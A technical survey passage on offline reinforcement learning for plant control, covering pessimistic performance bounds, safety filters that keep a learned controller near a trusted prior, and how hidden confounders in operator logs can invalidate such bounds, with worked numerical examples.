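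Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, extended this to runs with many decisions. Their algorithm works backwards from the last step. It adds a penalty Γ(s, a) to the predicted cost of each action, picks the lowest total and uses that total when it evaluates the step before. Suppose that, with probability at least 1 − δ, Γ is at least as large as the prediction error for every state, action and step simultaneously. The controller then costs at most twice the expected sum of the penalties along the optimal policy's runs more than the optimum. The same proof works with β in place of the optimal policy:

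J(π) ≤ J(β) + 2 · E_β[ Γ(s₀, a₀) + … + Γ(s_(H−1), a_(H−1)) ].

Here the average is over the operators' own states and actions, which the logs cover best.

A valid Γ is hard to find. Jin and colleagues provide one for plants whose costs and transition probabilities are linear in d known features. Their Γ is c·d·H·√(ln(2dHK/δ)) times a factor that shrinks as similar rows accumulate, where c is an unspecified constant, H is the number of decisions per run and K is the number of logged runs. Even with c = 1, the multiplier is about 8,000 for ten features, 200 decisions per run, 100 runs and δ = 0.05. After 100 rows with identical features, the penalty would still be around 800 for a step that can cost at most 1.

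### From an error band to a cost bound

HOFLON (Hybrid Offline Learning and Online Optimisation), the method of Durkin and colleagues, fits a critic to the observed discounted total that followed each logged row, instead of working backwards. The critic is a function that predicts Q^β. While the plant runs, a numerical solver searches for the action with the best score in the present state. The score is for taking that one action and then returning to past practice, although the controller chooses again at the next step.

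Chan and colleagues proposed a version called HOFLON-sGP, whose critic is a sparse Gaussian process. This kind of regression gives a standard deviation σ along with each prediction. The standard deviation is generally small near logged rows and grows away from them. Restated in costs, with Q̂ for the predicted value, the controller picks the action that minimises

Q̂(s, a) + κσ(s, a) + δ(s, a).

The multiplier κ sets the degree of pessimism. In this formula and the next few, δ(s, a) is a small penalty on changing the plant's inputs, not a failure probability.

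Assume that the true Q^β(s, a) is always within κσ(s, a) of Q̂(s, a), and let a be any action that the operators might have taken in state s.

1. The band holds at the chosen action, so Q^β(s, π(s)) ≤ Q̂(s, π(s)) + κσ(s, π(s)).
2. The move penalty is never negative, so adding δ(s, π(s)) to the right-hand side keeps the inequality true.
3. The right-hand side is now the score of π(s). Since π(s) has the lowest score, it is at most Q̂(s, a) + κσ(s, a) + δ(s, a).
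4. The band also holds at a, so Q̂(s, a) ≤ Q^β(s, a) + κσ(s, a). Therefore Q^β(s, π(s)) ≤ Q^β(s, a) + 2κσ(s, a) + δ(s, a).

Averaging over the actions of β turns Q^β(s, a) into V^β(s), and the performance-difference lemma then gives

J(π) ≤ J(β) + (1 / (1 − γ)) · E[ 2κσ(s, a) + δ(s, a) ],

where the states come from π and the actions from β. The uncertainty of the chosen action does not appear, because a large σ there would already have worsened its score. The bound has three premises, besides a solver that really finds the lowest score.

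- The error band is valid at every state that π visits, both for the chosen action and for those of β.
- β is a stationary Markov policy, which means that past practice chose its actions from the present state alone and in the same way throughout the logs.
- The logged totals are complete and do not stop when the record ends.

### Why the error band is the hardest premise

With κ = 3 and a well-calibrated critic, the true expected cost of an action fixed in advance has a 99.87% probability of being below the pessimistic estimate. But Chan and colleagues' solvers compare several hundred actions at each step and keep the one with the best score, which favours actions whose costs the critic has underestimated.

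In the example of ten set-points, an estimate has only a 0.13% chance of being more than three standard deviations too low. But the controller chooses an unfamiliar set-point only if its estimate falls below 70, which is 3.5 standard deviations below its true cost of 105. The band therefore rarely fails, but it has always failed when the controller leaves the familiar set-point. On a plant, the controller chooses between set-points in this way at every step.

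Checking the critic on logged runs is not enough to establish the band. Chan and colleagues' 95% intervals were well calibrated, containing 94% of the total costs in held-out runs, but those were costs of individual runs following the old controllers' actions. The proof requires a band on the expected total cost, which no log records, for actions that the new controller selects.

The other two premises are false in their study. The logs came from PI controllers with different tunings, whose actions also depended on the accumulated error. If aggressive tunings tend to choose a certain action, its logged totals also reflect the aggressive control that followed, and the critic's estimate for that action may include the resulting cost. Chan and colleagues left out the accumulated error because including it would have taken the critic outside its data. The error stayed frozen during much of each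 logged start-up but kept changing under the learned controller.

The logged totals also stop at the end of each run. *Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* (2025) gives the remainder when the lemma's sum stops after step m as γ^(m+1) times the expected value of the next state. At γ = 0.9, this remainder is negligible over a full 200-step run, but a row with ten steps left is missing 35% of its discounted weight, and each of the last 21 rows is missing more than a tenth. The critic cannot correct for this because its inputs do not include the time left in the run.

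### Fifteen start-ups per controller

Chan and colleagues tested the controller on a simulated polymerisation reactor from Durkin and colleagues. The controller has to bring the polymer concentration from zero to 100 kg/m³ and hold the temperature at 350 K. Every half hour for 100 hours, it can adjust the coolant temperature and the feed of initiator, the chemical that starts the reaction.

The logs contained 100 start-ups under PI control with randomly drawn tunings. Scores are total rewards, so higher is better. Each step earns up to 50 for being at the set-points, plus an amount for progress towards them. The logged start-ups averaged 10,414, and the best scored 12,327.

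Each learned controller had 15 test runs, three with different sequences of measurement noise for each of five separately fitted critics. A run counted as a failure if it scored below 6,000. The original HOFLON uses a critic built from decision trees and a penalty from an autoencoder, a neural network that reconstructs familiar combinations of state and action better than unfamiliar ones.

| Controller | Failed runs | Median score | Lowest score | Highest temperature (K) |
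|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logged PI control | 4 of 100 | 11,017 | 5,752 | 360.3 |
| Tree critic, no penalty | 4 of 15 | 13,020 | −2,782 | 374.7 |
| Tree critic, autoencoder penalty (HOFLON) | 0 of 15 | 13,393 | 12,411 | 363.6 |
| Tree critic, penalty × 10,000 | 0 of 15 | 13,372 | 13,013 | 356.8 |
| Gaussian process, κ = 0 | 13 of 15 | −261,594 | −261,752 | 567.7 |
| Gaussian process, κ = 3 | 0 of 15 | 13,464 | 13,398 | 355.7 |

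The runs at κ = 0 failed because the controller could set the coolant anywhere from 280 to 400 K, although it had stayed between 340.1 and 344.4 K in every logged run. Far from the logged data, the Gaussian process predicts the average of its training totals. After about ten hours, this average was better than the predictions for logged coolant temperatures, so the controller chose 400 K and the reactor overheated to more than 550 K. With κ = 3, the controller avoided such temperatures because of their large standard deviation, and even the worst run scored higher than the best logged start-up.

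By removing the autoencoder penalty from HOFLON, Chan and colleagues found that it had prevented all four failures. This was surprising because, at one logged start-up state, the penalty varied by only 0.024 units across all possible actions, while the critic's predictions varied by 247. They attribute the effect to the tree-based critic, which gives exactly the same prediction for whole ranges of actions, so even a tiny penalty can determine which action is chosen. The same penalty did harm when they added it to another type of Gaussian process at κ = 0. It determined the action wherever the predictions were flat, far from the logs, and the reactor overheated in all 15 runs. All 15 had also failed without the penalty, but the temperature had never passed 360 K. The penalty also isn't in units of cost, so it provides no error band for a proof.

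The tests are encouraging but narrow, because every run had the same initial state and plant, and only the measurement noise differed. Chan and colleagues also chose κ = 3 using the same three noise sequences, although with a different type of Gaussian process. Even if the 15 runs had been independent, zero failures would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to 18% at 95% confidence.

### What 258 units would allow

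On the held-out logged runs, the median σ was 4.3. With κ = 3 and γ = 0.9, the first part of the bound is

(2 × 3 × 4.3) / (1 − 0.9) = 258

units of discounted return. The move penalty adds less than 0.1.

The bound allows a loss slightly greater than the 247 units lost by choosing the worst action once instead of the best at the logged state in the ablation. Holding both set-points perfectly forever would be worth 50/(1 − 0.9) = 500 units, so the allowed loss is more than half of that.

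Test scores are not discounted, so 258 cannot be subtracted directly from 13,464. If a controller scored 25.8 less than past practice at every step, its discounted loss would be 258, which satisfies the bound. But its undiscounted loss over 200 steps would be 5,160. That would lower the score of an average start-up from 10,414 to 5,254, which counts as a failure.

The real bound may well be larger than 258, because σ = 4.3 is a median over logged states and actions, while the formula requires an average over the states the controller visits. During the first 20 hours, 7.5% of the controller's steps were outside the region the logs covered. If states with σ = 100 had 5% of the weight in the average and the rest had σ = 4.3, the bound would be about 545.

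The bound can be this weak even when test results are good, because the proof allows for the largest possible error at every step, always in the harmful direction. Actual errors were probably smaller, and many would have cancelled out. For example, a smooth critic that underestimates the cost of one coolant temperature will usually underestimate the cost of nearby temperatures too, which leaves their ranking unchanged.

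The proof also leaves out the margin by which the chosen action outscores past practice. SPIBB's theorem subtracts the saving that its model predicts, but this bound subtracts nothing, so its slack can never be negative. It therefore could not have guaranteed any improvement, even though the median test run scored 29% above the historical average.

Reducing κ to 0.5 lowers the bound to 43 units, but a band of half a standard deviation would contain the true value only 38% of the time. None of the 60 test runs at κ = 0.5, 1, 2 and 3 failed, so the tests do not show how wide the band has to be.

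A small σ on logged runs is not reassuring either. Chan and colleagues also tried a Gaussian process with a different assumption about how smoothly returns vary. It was about as accurate on held-out runs, and its median σ was only 3.6, which reduces the bound to 216 at κ = 3. Yet the resulting controller settled 2 K above the temperature set-point, and for κ between 0.5 and 2 it typically spent all its time after the first 20 hours outside the logged region. Other training settings also differed, so the smoothness assumption may not be the only cause.

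Chan and colleagues call their derivation a heuristic justification and say that it does not guarantee the performance of the controller they tested, which seems right. The inequality explains why penalising σ should help, and it did help in the simulations of this reactor.

### Relative pessimism

HOFLON-sGP's bound depends on errors in states that the controller has yet to visit. Exchanging π and β in the performance-difference lemma moves the average to logged states:

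J(π) − J(β) = (1 / (1 − γ)) · E[ Q^π(s, π(s)) − Q^π(s, a) ],

where s and a now come from past practice. The difficulty is now Q^π, the cost if the learned controller makes all later decisions, which the logs do not record directly.

*Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2022) deals with this through relative pessimism, which minimises the worst-case cost relative to the behaviour policy instead of the worst-case cost itself. Its method, ATAC, is a game between a policy and a critic. For a policy π and a candidate f for Q^π, let D(π, f) be the average of f(s, π(s)) − f(s, a) over the logged rows. The value of Q^π at one step must equal the cost of that step plus γ times its value at the next, and B(π, f) measures how badly f violates this relation. The critic picks the f that maximises D − w·B, where w is a weight chosen by the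 engineer, and ATAC then adjusts the policy to minimise D.

With unlimited data, the guarantee takes four steps.

1. The true Q^π has B = 0, so it gives the critic a score of exactly (1 − γ)(J(π) − J(β)).
2. The critic's choice scores at least as high, and B is never negative, so D(π, f) is at least (1 − γ)(J(π) − J(β)).
3. If π = β, then D is zero for every f.
4. The policy with the smallest D therefore has D ≤ 0, and so J(π) ≤ J(β).

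The proof requires that the critic can represent Q^π for every policy π under consideration, and that β is one of those policies. It holds for any w ≥ 0. When w = 0, the recorded costs do not affect the critic. If the critic can represent enough functions, one of them makes any departure from past practice look harmful, so the best policy is to imitate β.

With N independent rows, the slack is of order

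(V / (1 − γ)) · √(d/N) + w·V²·d / ((1 − γ)N),

plus an allowance for imperfect optimisation. V is the largest possible discounted total, and d measures how many different critics and policies the method can represent. For a finite number of them, d is roughly the logarithm of that number divided by δ, with δ again the failure probability.

Cheng and colleagues do not give the constants, but a crude calculation shows the scale. A neural network with 100,000 weights of 32 bits each has at most 2^3,200,000 combinations of weights, so d is about 2.2 million. If the constant is 1 and γ = 0.9, reducing the first term to a tenth of V takes about 22 billion rows, or 42,000 years of one-minute records. Counting every combination probably exaggerates the requirement, but this theorem does not give a useful slack for such a network.

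A second theorem covers larger improvements. With a well-chosen w, ATAC can compete with any policy whose states and actions the logs cover well. Its statistical error shrinks as N^(−1/3), so halving the error takes eight times as much data. The theorem also requires that the critic can represent the result of updating any of its functions by one step.

Cheng and colleagues tested a neural-network version of ATAC on D4RL, a standard collection of datasets from simulated robots. A score of 0 corresponds to random actions and 100 to an expert. On all 12 datasets of walking, hopping and running robots, ATAC scored higher than the policy that had produced the data, in one case raising the score from 14.9 to 102.5. They picked w separately for each dataset by trying the resulting policies in the simulator, which a plant owner could not do from logs alone.

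ATAC did worse than the behaviour that produced the data on all eight robot-hand datasets containing human demonstrations, in one case scoring 0.1 against the behaviour's 86.1. None of the other offline methods improved on the demonstrations either. Cheng and colleagues suspect that people's actions depended on more than the present state, so the method could not represent β. Operators' decisions may well depend on earlier events too, which makes these eight datasets more relevant to a control room than the twelve successes.

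*Optimization Solution Functions as Deterministic Policies for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Khattar and Jin, 2024) combines ATAC's game with a policy that, like model predictive control, solves a planning problem at each step. Learning adjusts the parameters of that problem. Under regularity conditions, the effect of a parameter error on the present action decays exponentially with the distance to the step that the parameter belongs to. But the conditions hold only near the best parameters, and the stated error rate has one term that shrinks as N^(−1/3) and another that more data does not reduce.

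### Choosing a different reference

A plant owner may want to beat a policy other than the one that produced the logs. *Adversarial Model for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Bhardwaj, Xie and colleagues, 2023) extends relative pessimism to any reference policy that a computer can evaluate. For a chilled-water plant, the reference could be retuned rules that were not yet in use when the logs were recorded.

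Their method, ARMOR, keeps every plant model that fits the logs nearly as well as the best one and chooses the policy that minimises

max over models M of [ J_M(π) − J_M(π_ref) ].

ARMOR's objective is Petrik and colleagues' robust baseline regret, but its models can be neural networks instead of tables. If the set of models contains the true plant and the reference is one of the available policies, the chosen policy's cost is no higher than the reference's. This bound has zero slack for any amount of data, because ARMOR can always return the reference.

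Bhardwaj and colleagues also prove that a guaranteed improvement is sometimes impossible. Suppose the existing rules are optimal for one of the plant models consistent with the logs. No other controller can cost less on that model, so none is guaranteed to cost less than the existing rules. An owner whose engineers tuned the rules on a good simulator may therefore get the same rules back.

The practical version of ARMOR trains neural networks to find both the policy and the worst model, and it replaces the limit on model fit with adjustable weights. Bhardwaj and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee fails if training does not find a sufficiently bad model. The policy then looks safe only because the search missed models in which it would perform badly.

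They tested it on 14 D4RL datasets, with a near-expert reference that took actions outside the data. The learned policy was no worse than the reference on all 14 and clearly better on five. However, "no worse" meant that the confidence intervals overlapped, which can also happen when a policy is somewhat worse. In addition, the learned policy was the reference plus a correction, so it could match the reference by keeping the correction close to zero.

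## Bounds enforced in every run by staying near a trusted controller

A software filter can also limit the learned controller's cost while the plant is running, without predicting that cost. At each step, the filter compares the learned action with that of a control prior, such as the rules that already run the plant, and moves the learned action closer to the prior's if the difference could raise the cost too much. The limit holds even if the learned controller performs badly, because the proof concerns only the filter.

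One such filter, the anytime method that Yang and colleagues published in 2023, enforces C_h(π) ≤ (1 + λ) C_h(π†) + hb at every step h of each episode, where C_h is the cost so far and π† is the prior. The other, which Yang and colleagues designed for water pumps in 2025, keeps the accumulated risk score at or below 1 + λ times the prior's, a property called (1 + λ)-safety. The pumping method needs equations for the plant, whereas the anytime method needs only limits on how strongly the plant can react.

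### Why a fixed blend fails

The simplest filter would mix the two actions in a constant ratio, such as 20% learned and 80% prior, but this can exceed the risk limit. Suppose a tank's risk score is the square of its distance from the nominal level, and the prior's action would leave it 1 m³ too low. The prior's score is 1, and with λ = 0.4 the limit is 1.4. If the learned action would leave the tank 20 m³ too low, the blend leaves it 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 1 = 4.8 m³ too low, which scores about 23.

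A smaller learned share would reduce the damage, but Yang and colleagues prove that if the learned action can be arbitrarily bad relative to the best achievable result, no fixed share above zero guarantees the bound for any finite λ. The learned action can be that bad even though a pump's range is limited, because when the best achievable score is close to zero, even a small error is many times larger than that score.

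A blend of two controllers can also perform worse than either controller alone. Li, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Equipping Black-Box Policies with Model-Based Advice for Stable Nonlinear Control*, prove this for linear plants with at least two state variables and an equal number of independent inputs. For any fixed blending weight strictly between 0 and 1 and almost any linear controller, there is a second controller that is stable alone but makes the blend unstable.

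For example, let x and y be a plant's temperature and pressure errors. Under one controller, the next x is ½x + 4y and the next y is ½y, so y shrinks toward zero and x eventually does too. The other controller does the same with x and y exchanged. Under an equal blend of the two, the next x is ½x + 2y and the next y is 2x + ½y. If both errors start at 1, they grow to 2.5, then 6.25, and keep growing.

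### Charging for later costs in advance

A more flexible filter would use the learned action whenever the total cost stays within the limit, and otherwise move towards the prior's action until it does. This can leave the filter with no permissible action. Suppose λ = 0.1 and b = 0, the prior has accumulated a cost of 100, and the learned controller has accumulated 110, which is the limit. The prior's next step would add 1, raising the limit to 111.1. But the learned controller's earlier actions have left the real plant in a worse state, where every available action adds at least 3, so the total will be at least 113 whatever the filter does.

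The filter must therefore account for an action's later effects when it permits the action. The anytime method uses a number Γ, the most that one unit of deviation from the prior's action can add to the total cost of the current and all later steps. A simplified version of the calculation follows.

1. After 50 steps, the prior has cost 100. With λ = 0.1 and b = 0.1, the limit is 1.1 × 100 + 50 × 0.1 = 115.
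2. The plant has spent 108, so 7 units are left.
3. If Γ = 4, the next action may differ from the prior's by 7/4 = 1.75.
4. If the learned action differs by 3, the filter replaces it with the nearest permitted action, which differs by 1.75 in the same direction. This replacement is called projection.

The result is still a blend, with a learned share of 58% in this case, but the share now depends on how much allowance is left. The calculation does not need to account for the prior's own cost in the next step, because the limit rises by slightly more than that cost.

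The value of Γ comes from four properties of the plant and the prior:

Γ = L_c + L_c (1 + L_π) L_f · [p(0) + p(1) + p(2) + …].

L_c, L_f and L_π are Lipschitz constants. L_c limits how much a step's cost can change per unit of change in the state or action. L_f does the same for the next state, and L_π limits how much the prior's action can change per unit of change in the state. The function p(k) limits how much of a difference in state can remain after the prior has run for k steps. If L_c = L_f = 1, L_π = ½ and differences halve at every step, the bracket adds up to 2 and Γ = 1 + 1.5 × 2 = 4.

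If differences shrink by only 10% a step, the bracket adds up to about 10, Γ is 16 and the permitted deviation falls from 1.75 to 0.44. If they never shrink and 200 steps remain, Γ is 301 and the permitted deviation is 0.02. The method is therefore of little use in long runs unless the prior brings the plant back to much the same course after a disturbance.

### What the prior would have cost

The calculation above used 100 as the prior's cost, although nobody observes that cost, and left out any further costs that earlier deviations may cause.

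The anytime method computes a lower bound on the prior's cost by subtracting from the observed cost the most that past deviations could have added. Suppose the observed cost is 108, and past deviations could have added up to 10 so far and could add another 2 later. The prior would then have cost at least 98, so the limit is 1.1 × 98 + 5 = 112.8. Subtracting the 108 already incurred and the 2 still to come leaves 2.8, so the next action may differ from the prior's by 0.7 instead of 1.75.

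This caution can leave the learned controller less freedom when it performs better. Suppose it had controlled well and spent only 90 instead of 108. The prior might then have cost as little as 80, which gives a limit of 93. Subtracting 90 and 2 leaves 1 unit, which permits a deviation of only 0.25, less than when the controller spent 108. The limit is this strict because the filter cannot distinguish a low cost due to good control from one due to an easy day.

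Yang and colleagues also define a simpler allowance that does not depend on observed costs. Each step adds λε + b to it, where ε is the lowest possible cost of a step, and each deviation subtracts Γ times its size. With ε = 1 and the numbers above, a step adds 0.2, so the first action may differ from the prior's by at most 0.05. At each step, the filter uses the larger of the two allowances. The published formula for the allowance based on observed costs omits the b added in earlier steps, which is safe but would forfeit 5 units in the example. The prior's action is always permitted, so the filter always has an action to choose.

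### Simulating the prior alongside the plant

The pumping method avoids most of this guesswork by calculating what the prior would have done. A tank's next level is its present level plus the water pumped in, minus the water consumed. Suppose the real tank and a simulated one both start at 40 m³ and the building uses 6 m³ in an hour. If the learned controller pumps 2 m³ and the prior would have pumped 5 m³, the real tank ends at 36 m³ and the simulated one at 39 m³. The simulated level is exact because the water meter measures consumption. For the next hour, the method calculates the prior's action from the simulated level of 39 m³, not the real level of 36 m³.

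The computer can therefore add up the prior's score exactly, and the learned controller can use whatever it has saved. If the learned controller has scored 90 where the prior scored 100, then with λ = 0.1 its remaining allowance is 1.1 × 100 − 90 = 20.

Part of that allowance has to stay in reserve, because a difference between the two tanks affects later scores. If the simulated tank is a away from the nominal level and the real tank is a further d away, then

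(a + d)² ≤ (1 + λ)a² + (1 + 1/λ)d².

The bound already includes the first term on the right, so the reserve has to cover only the second. With λ = 0.4, a difference of 1 m³ between the tank levels can add 3.5 per hour, or 70 over 20 remaining hours. The filter permits an action only if the score so far plus the reserve stays within the limit. With 35 units available for the reserve and 20 hours left, the levels may differ by at most √(35/70) ≈ 0.7 m³. This check doesn't require the coming hour's consumption, because consumption lowers both tanks equally.

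The controller may always copy the simulated prior's pumping, because the difference then stays the same and the reserve covers its effects hour by hour. Yang and colleagues use a somewhat larger reserve than the proof requires, because large early deviations would leave little freedom later.

A smaller λ therefore restricts the controller both by lowering the limit and by raising the reserve for the same difference in level, from 70 at λ = 0.4 to 220 at λ = 0.1. The reserve also depends on how differences change over time in the plant. A tank preserves them, but if a plant could amplify them by 10% a step, the reserve at the start of a 24-step run would be about 19 times as large.

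### What an engineer has to know

The guarantees can fail if the assumed constants are too small. In the first example, if the true Γ were 8 instead of the assumed 4, the deviation of 1.75 could add 14, bringing the total to 122 against a limit of 115. Constants that are too large preserve the guarantees but make the filter stricter than necessary. Yang and colleagues expect engineers to get these constants from their knowledge of the system. Logs can reveal that a constant is too small but can't confirm that it is large enough, because the plant may react more strongly outside the logged range.

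The anytime method also needs a prior that responds smoothly. A rule that starts a second chiller when the load passes 720 kW fails this condition, because the action jumps between 719 and 721 kW and no finite L_π covers the jump. Many other rule-based controllers would fail it too. The pumping method does not need a smooth prior, because its proof relies on copying the simulated prior's actions, whatever rule produced them.

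The pumping method requires the plant's equations before each action and the disturbances after it. This is realistic for a tank with a meter. For a reactor, an engineer would have to calculate the temperatures and concentrations that different actions would have produced, and errors in these calculated values could grow from step to step.

The pumping method also assumes that the risk score curves upwards in every direction, as a squared quantity does. An electricity bill proportional to the water pumped does not curve, so an owner cannot bound the bill by substituting it for the risk score. The anytime method can bound a cost of that kind.

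*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) replaces known constants with a statistical model of the plant. Before each action, a computer adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking that action and following the prior policy from then on. If the total is below a budget fixed in advance, the learned policy acts. Otherwise the prior does. For example, ignoring discounting, with a budget of 115 and a cost so far of 90, the learned policy would act if the estimate were 20 but not if it were 30. The guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − δ, provided the model's error limits are valid. The budget does not rise on a hard day, even if the prior would have had a higher cost too.

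### Tests in a simulated data centre

Yang and colleagues tested the anytime method on scheduling jobs that a data centre can postpone. Running these jobs when renewable power is plentiful reduces emissions, but delaying them builds up a backlog x, with a cost of x² + x + 1 per step. The method's constants exist only if the backlog has a maximum, because the slope of this cost grows with x. The prior kept the backlog as low as possible, regardless of emissions and revenue. The simulation used hourly records of Californian renewable generation and cloud computing demand from 2019, with three months for training and the last two for testing.

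The prior's backlog cost averaged 27.9 per episode and never exceeded 35.0. A controller trained only for emissions and revenue averaged 2,070, with a worst case of 5,016. Training with a limit on the average cost kept the average within that limit, but 27.5% of test episodes exceeded the per-episode limit at λ = 2 and 58.6% at λ = 6. With the filter, no episode exceeded the per-episode limit, even when the learned controller was a neural network with random weights.

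The random network was safe but performed very badly on emissions and revenue. Controllers trained with the filter in place did better than those given the filter after training, because they learned to use the limited range of actions it allowed.

The limits in these tests were generous. At λ = 2, the controller's cost could be up to three times the prior's, plus 2 per step. Yang and colleagues' theory suggests why tighter limits are hard to combine with good performance. Suppose the best action differs from the prior's by up to one unit, with Γ = 4 and ε = 1. The allowance added at each step is certain to cover that difference only if λ + b is at least 4. With λ = 0.1, b would have to be 3.9, which would raise the limit after 50 steps from 115 to 305.

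### Tests on rooftop water tanks

The pumping tests simulated 75-metre buildings with 80 m³ rooftop tanks and a nominal level of 40 m³. Yang and colleagues trained a neural network on the water use of four university residence halls, scaled up tenfold. They expanded the records of two other halls into a year of demand for 20 test buildings. Carbon intensity and electricity prices were Californian data from 2022 for training and 2023 for testing. The prior was online gradient descent, a simple method that adjusts pumping step by step to reduce the risk score without predicting demand. A second test added random noise to the demand, with a standard deviation equal to 30% of maximum demand.

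| Controller | Average energy cost (US$) | Average carbon (kg) | Highest risk ratio | Energy cost, noisy demand (US$) | Highest risk ratio, noisy demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 7,344 | 17,994 | 2.04 | 7,610 | 4.09 |
| Learned controller alone | 6,169 | 16,123 | 6.17 | 6,516 | 11.00 |
| Fixed blend, 20% learned | 7,190 | 17,668 | 2.44 | 7,391 | 3.32 |
| Filter, λ = 0.4 | 6,872 | 17,037 | 2.76 | 6,901 | 4.36 |
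| Filter, λ = 0.8 | 6,690 | 16,526 | 3.40 | 6,798 | 5.68 |

The paper defines the risk ratio relative to the prior, but the table gives the prior a ratio of 2.04 instead of 1, so the table must use some other reference, probably the best result achievable with hindsight. The filter never broke its limit in either test, but the learned controller often did when run without the filter, and on one day it let a tank fall to 10 m³.

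At λ = 0.4, the owner accepts up to 40% more risk than under the prior and saves 6.4% of the energy cost. At λ = 0.8 the saving is 8.9%, compared with 16% for the learned controller alone. With λ = 0 the filter reproduces the prior, and with a large enough λ it no longer changes the learned actions.

The fixed blend had lower risk ratios than the filter, but the comparison is uneven because the blend used a different prior, which predicts demand an hour ahead and had a risk ratio of only 1.14. The blend still broke the (1 + λ) limit in some episodes and saved only about 2%. When Yang and colleagues gave the filter the blend's prior, the filter's energy and carbon costs rose, because a less risky prior sets a stricter limit.

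Since the simulations were built to satisfy the theorems' conditions, the absence of violations mainly confirms that the filters were programmed correctly. It does not show how they would behave on a plant whose constants or equations differ slightly from those assumed. The savings are more informative, since no theorem determines their size.

### Learning how far to trust a prediction

The filters belong to the wider field of learning-augmented control, which combines machine learning with methods that have guarantees. *Learning-Augmented Control* (Li, 2025) blends predictions instead of actions. Its model predictive controller plans with a weighted average of machine-learned forecasts and cautious default values. Once the true values are known, the algorithm adjusts the weight based on the size of the errors.

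In a simulated tracking task of 200 steps, Li corrupted the forecasts at two of every five steps during the middle third. The method's weight on the forecasts fell almost to zero, and it had the lowest total cost of the four controllers. Ordinary predictive control, which kept relying on the forecasts, became unstable.

The learning-augmented controller's cost is guaranteed to be at most (1 + √ζ)² times the lowest cost achievable in hindsight, where ζ here combines the forecast errors, the limited planning horizon and the cost of learning the weight. If ζ = 0.04, the ratio is at most 1.44, so the controller could cost up to 20% more than a prior that costs 1.2 times the optimum in the same episode. An owner therefore cannot choose a λ and be guaranteed a cost within 1 + λ times the prior's.

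Li and colleagues' earlier method blends the learned and trusted controllers' actions, but the learned controller's share can only decrease during a run. The method guarantees that the plant settles if its dynamics are close enough to linear, but it bounds the cost only if the learned policy is nearly optimal. Li and colleagues tested it on electric-vehicle charging, using a policy trained on data from before the COVID-19 pandemic. After charging habits changed, the method's average reward was 1,951, compared with 1,540 for the learned policy alone.

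### A reference that a computer can run

Both of Yang and colleagues' filters need the prior's action at every step. A rule-based controller can supply it, but human operators cannot, especially for a simulated plant that has drifted from the real one. A PI controller in the pumping method's simulation would need to keep its own accumulated error, separate from the real plant's.

Logs of operators' decisions can only provide an imitation policy, fitted to predict their actions. The per-episode bound is then relative to the cost of the imitation policy, including the cost of any mistakes it makes. The anytime method would also need proof that the effects of disturbances fade over time under the imitation policy, and accurate predictions on logged data do not prove this.

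An engineer can still connect the two guarantees on average. If a separate argument shows that J(π†) ≤ J(β) + ζ, where ζ is again the slack, then averaging the anytime bound over episodes of H steps gives

J(π) ≤ (1 + λ)(J(β) + ζ) + Hb.

With J(β) = 100, ζ = 5, λ = 0.1, b = 0.1 and 50 steps, the expected cost is at most 120.5. If the imitation guarantee is statistical, its failure probability δ also applies to this bound.

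No such connection exists for individual days. Suppose a valve sticks. The operators would have noticed and kept the day's cost to 100, while the imitation would have missed it and run up a cost of 300. The filter would then allow the learned controller a cost of up to 335.

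## What the logs must satisfy for a bound to be true

A bound computed from logs depends on the assumptions that the logged state includes everything that influenced both the operators' choice and its result, that the engineer knows how the operators chose, that no runs are missing, and that the plant will respond as it used to. The first assumption can fail if, for example, operators recognise a sticking valve by its sound, which the historian does not record. If any of these assumptions is false, more data of the same kind usually doesn't help, because the estimate converges to a wrong value.

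### A noise that reverses the comparison

Suppose a reactor's feed pump rattles in half of all runs. Operators choose between a fast and a slow feed, and mostly choose the slow one when they hear the rattle. The log records the feed rate and the cost of each run, but not the rattle.

| Pump | Share of runs with fast feed | Cost with fast feed | Cost with slow feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 90% | 20 | 30 |
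| Rattling | 10% | 80 | 50 |

Nine in ten of the logged fast runs had a quiet pump, so their average cost is 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 80 = 26. The slow runs average 0.1 × 30 + 0.9 × 50 = 48, which is 22 more. But a controller that always used fast feed would also use it when the pump rattles, and would cost 50 on average, against 40 for one that always used slow feed. The operators average 37, so the owner would lose 13 by switching to constant fast feed, although the logged average for fast runs implies a saving of 11. No controller without access to the sound can match the operators, because every mixture of fast and slow feed costs at least 40 on average.

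Importance sampling fails here because the plant's probabilities no longer cancel. Given only the recorded data, the chance of fast feed is 50%, so every fast run gets a weight of 1/0.5 = 2. The correct weights are 1/0.9 with a quiet pump and 1/0.1 with a rattling one. Bounds from visit counts fail from the start because the logged responses to fast feed come mostly from quiet pumps. As visits accumulate, the uncertainty set shrinks around that unrepresentative response until it excludes the true plant.

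A hidden confounder is an unrecorded influence on both a decision and its outcome. Kallus and Zhou (2018) give a medical example in *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement*. An observational study suggested that hormone replacement therapy reduced coronary heart disease by 40–50%, but researchers had to stop the treatment early in the parallel clinical trial because heart disease had become dangerously more common.

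### Limiting the hidden influence

Kallus and Zhou's repair is to assume a limit on how much the hidden information could have changed the operators' choices. Let ẽ be the probability of the logged action given the recorded data, and e its probability given what the operators also knew about the likely cost. The assumption is that

1/Γ ≤ [e / (1 − e)] / [ẽ / (1 − ẽ)] ≤ Γ,

where Γ is a number the engineer chooses. Γ = 1 means no hidden influence. With Γ = 2, an action that looks like a coin toss in the logs could really have had any probability from one third to two thirds. The correct weight then lies between 1.5 and 3 instead of being exactly 2.

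The method finds the weights in these ranges that make a candidate controller look worst relative to a baseline, and then picks the controller whose worst case is best. In the pump example, suppose the baseline is "always slow" and the candidate is "always fast". At Γ = 1 the candidate appears to save 22. The guaranteed saving is 15.5 at Γ = 2 and falls to zero at Γ = 5.4. The operators' true odds were 9 to 1, so the correct value is Γ = 9, where the worst case is a loss of 10, equal to the actual loss. An engineer who assumed Γ = 2 would have made no error in the proof, but would have expected to save at least 15.5 and instead lost 10.

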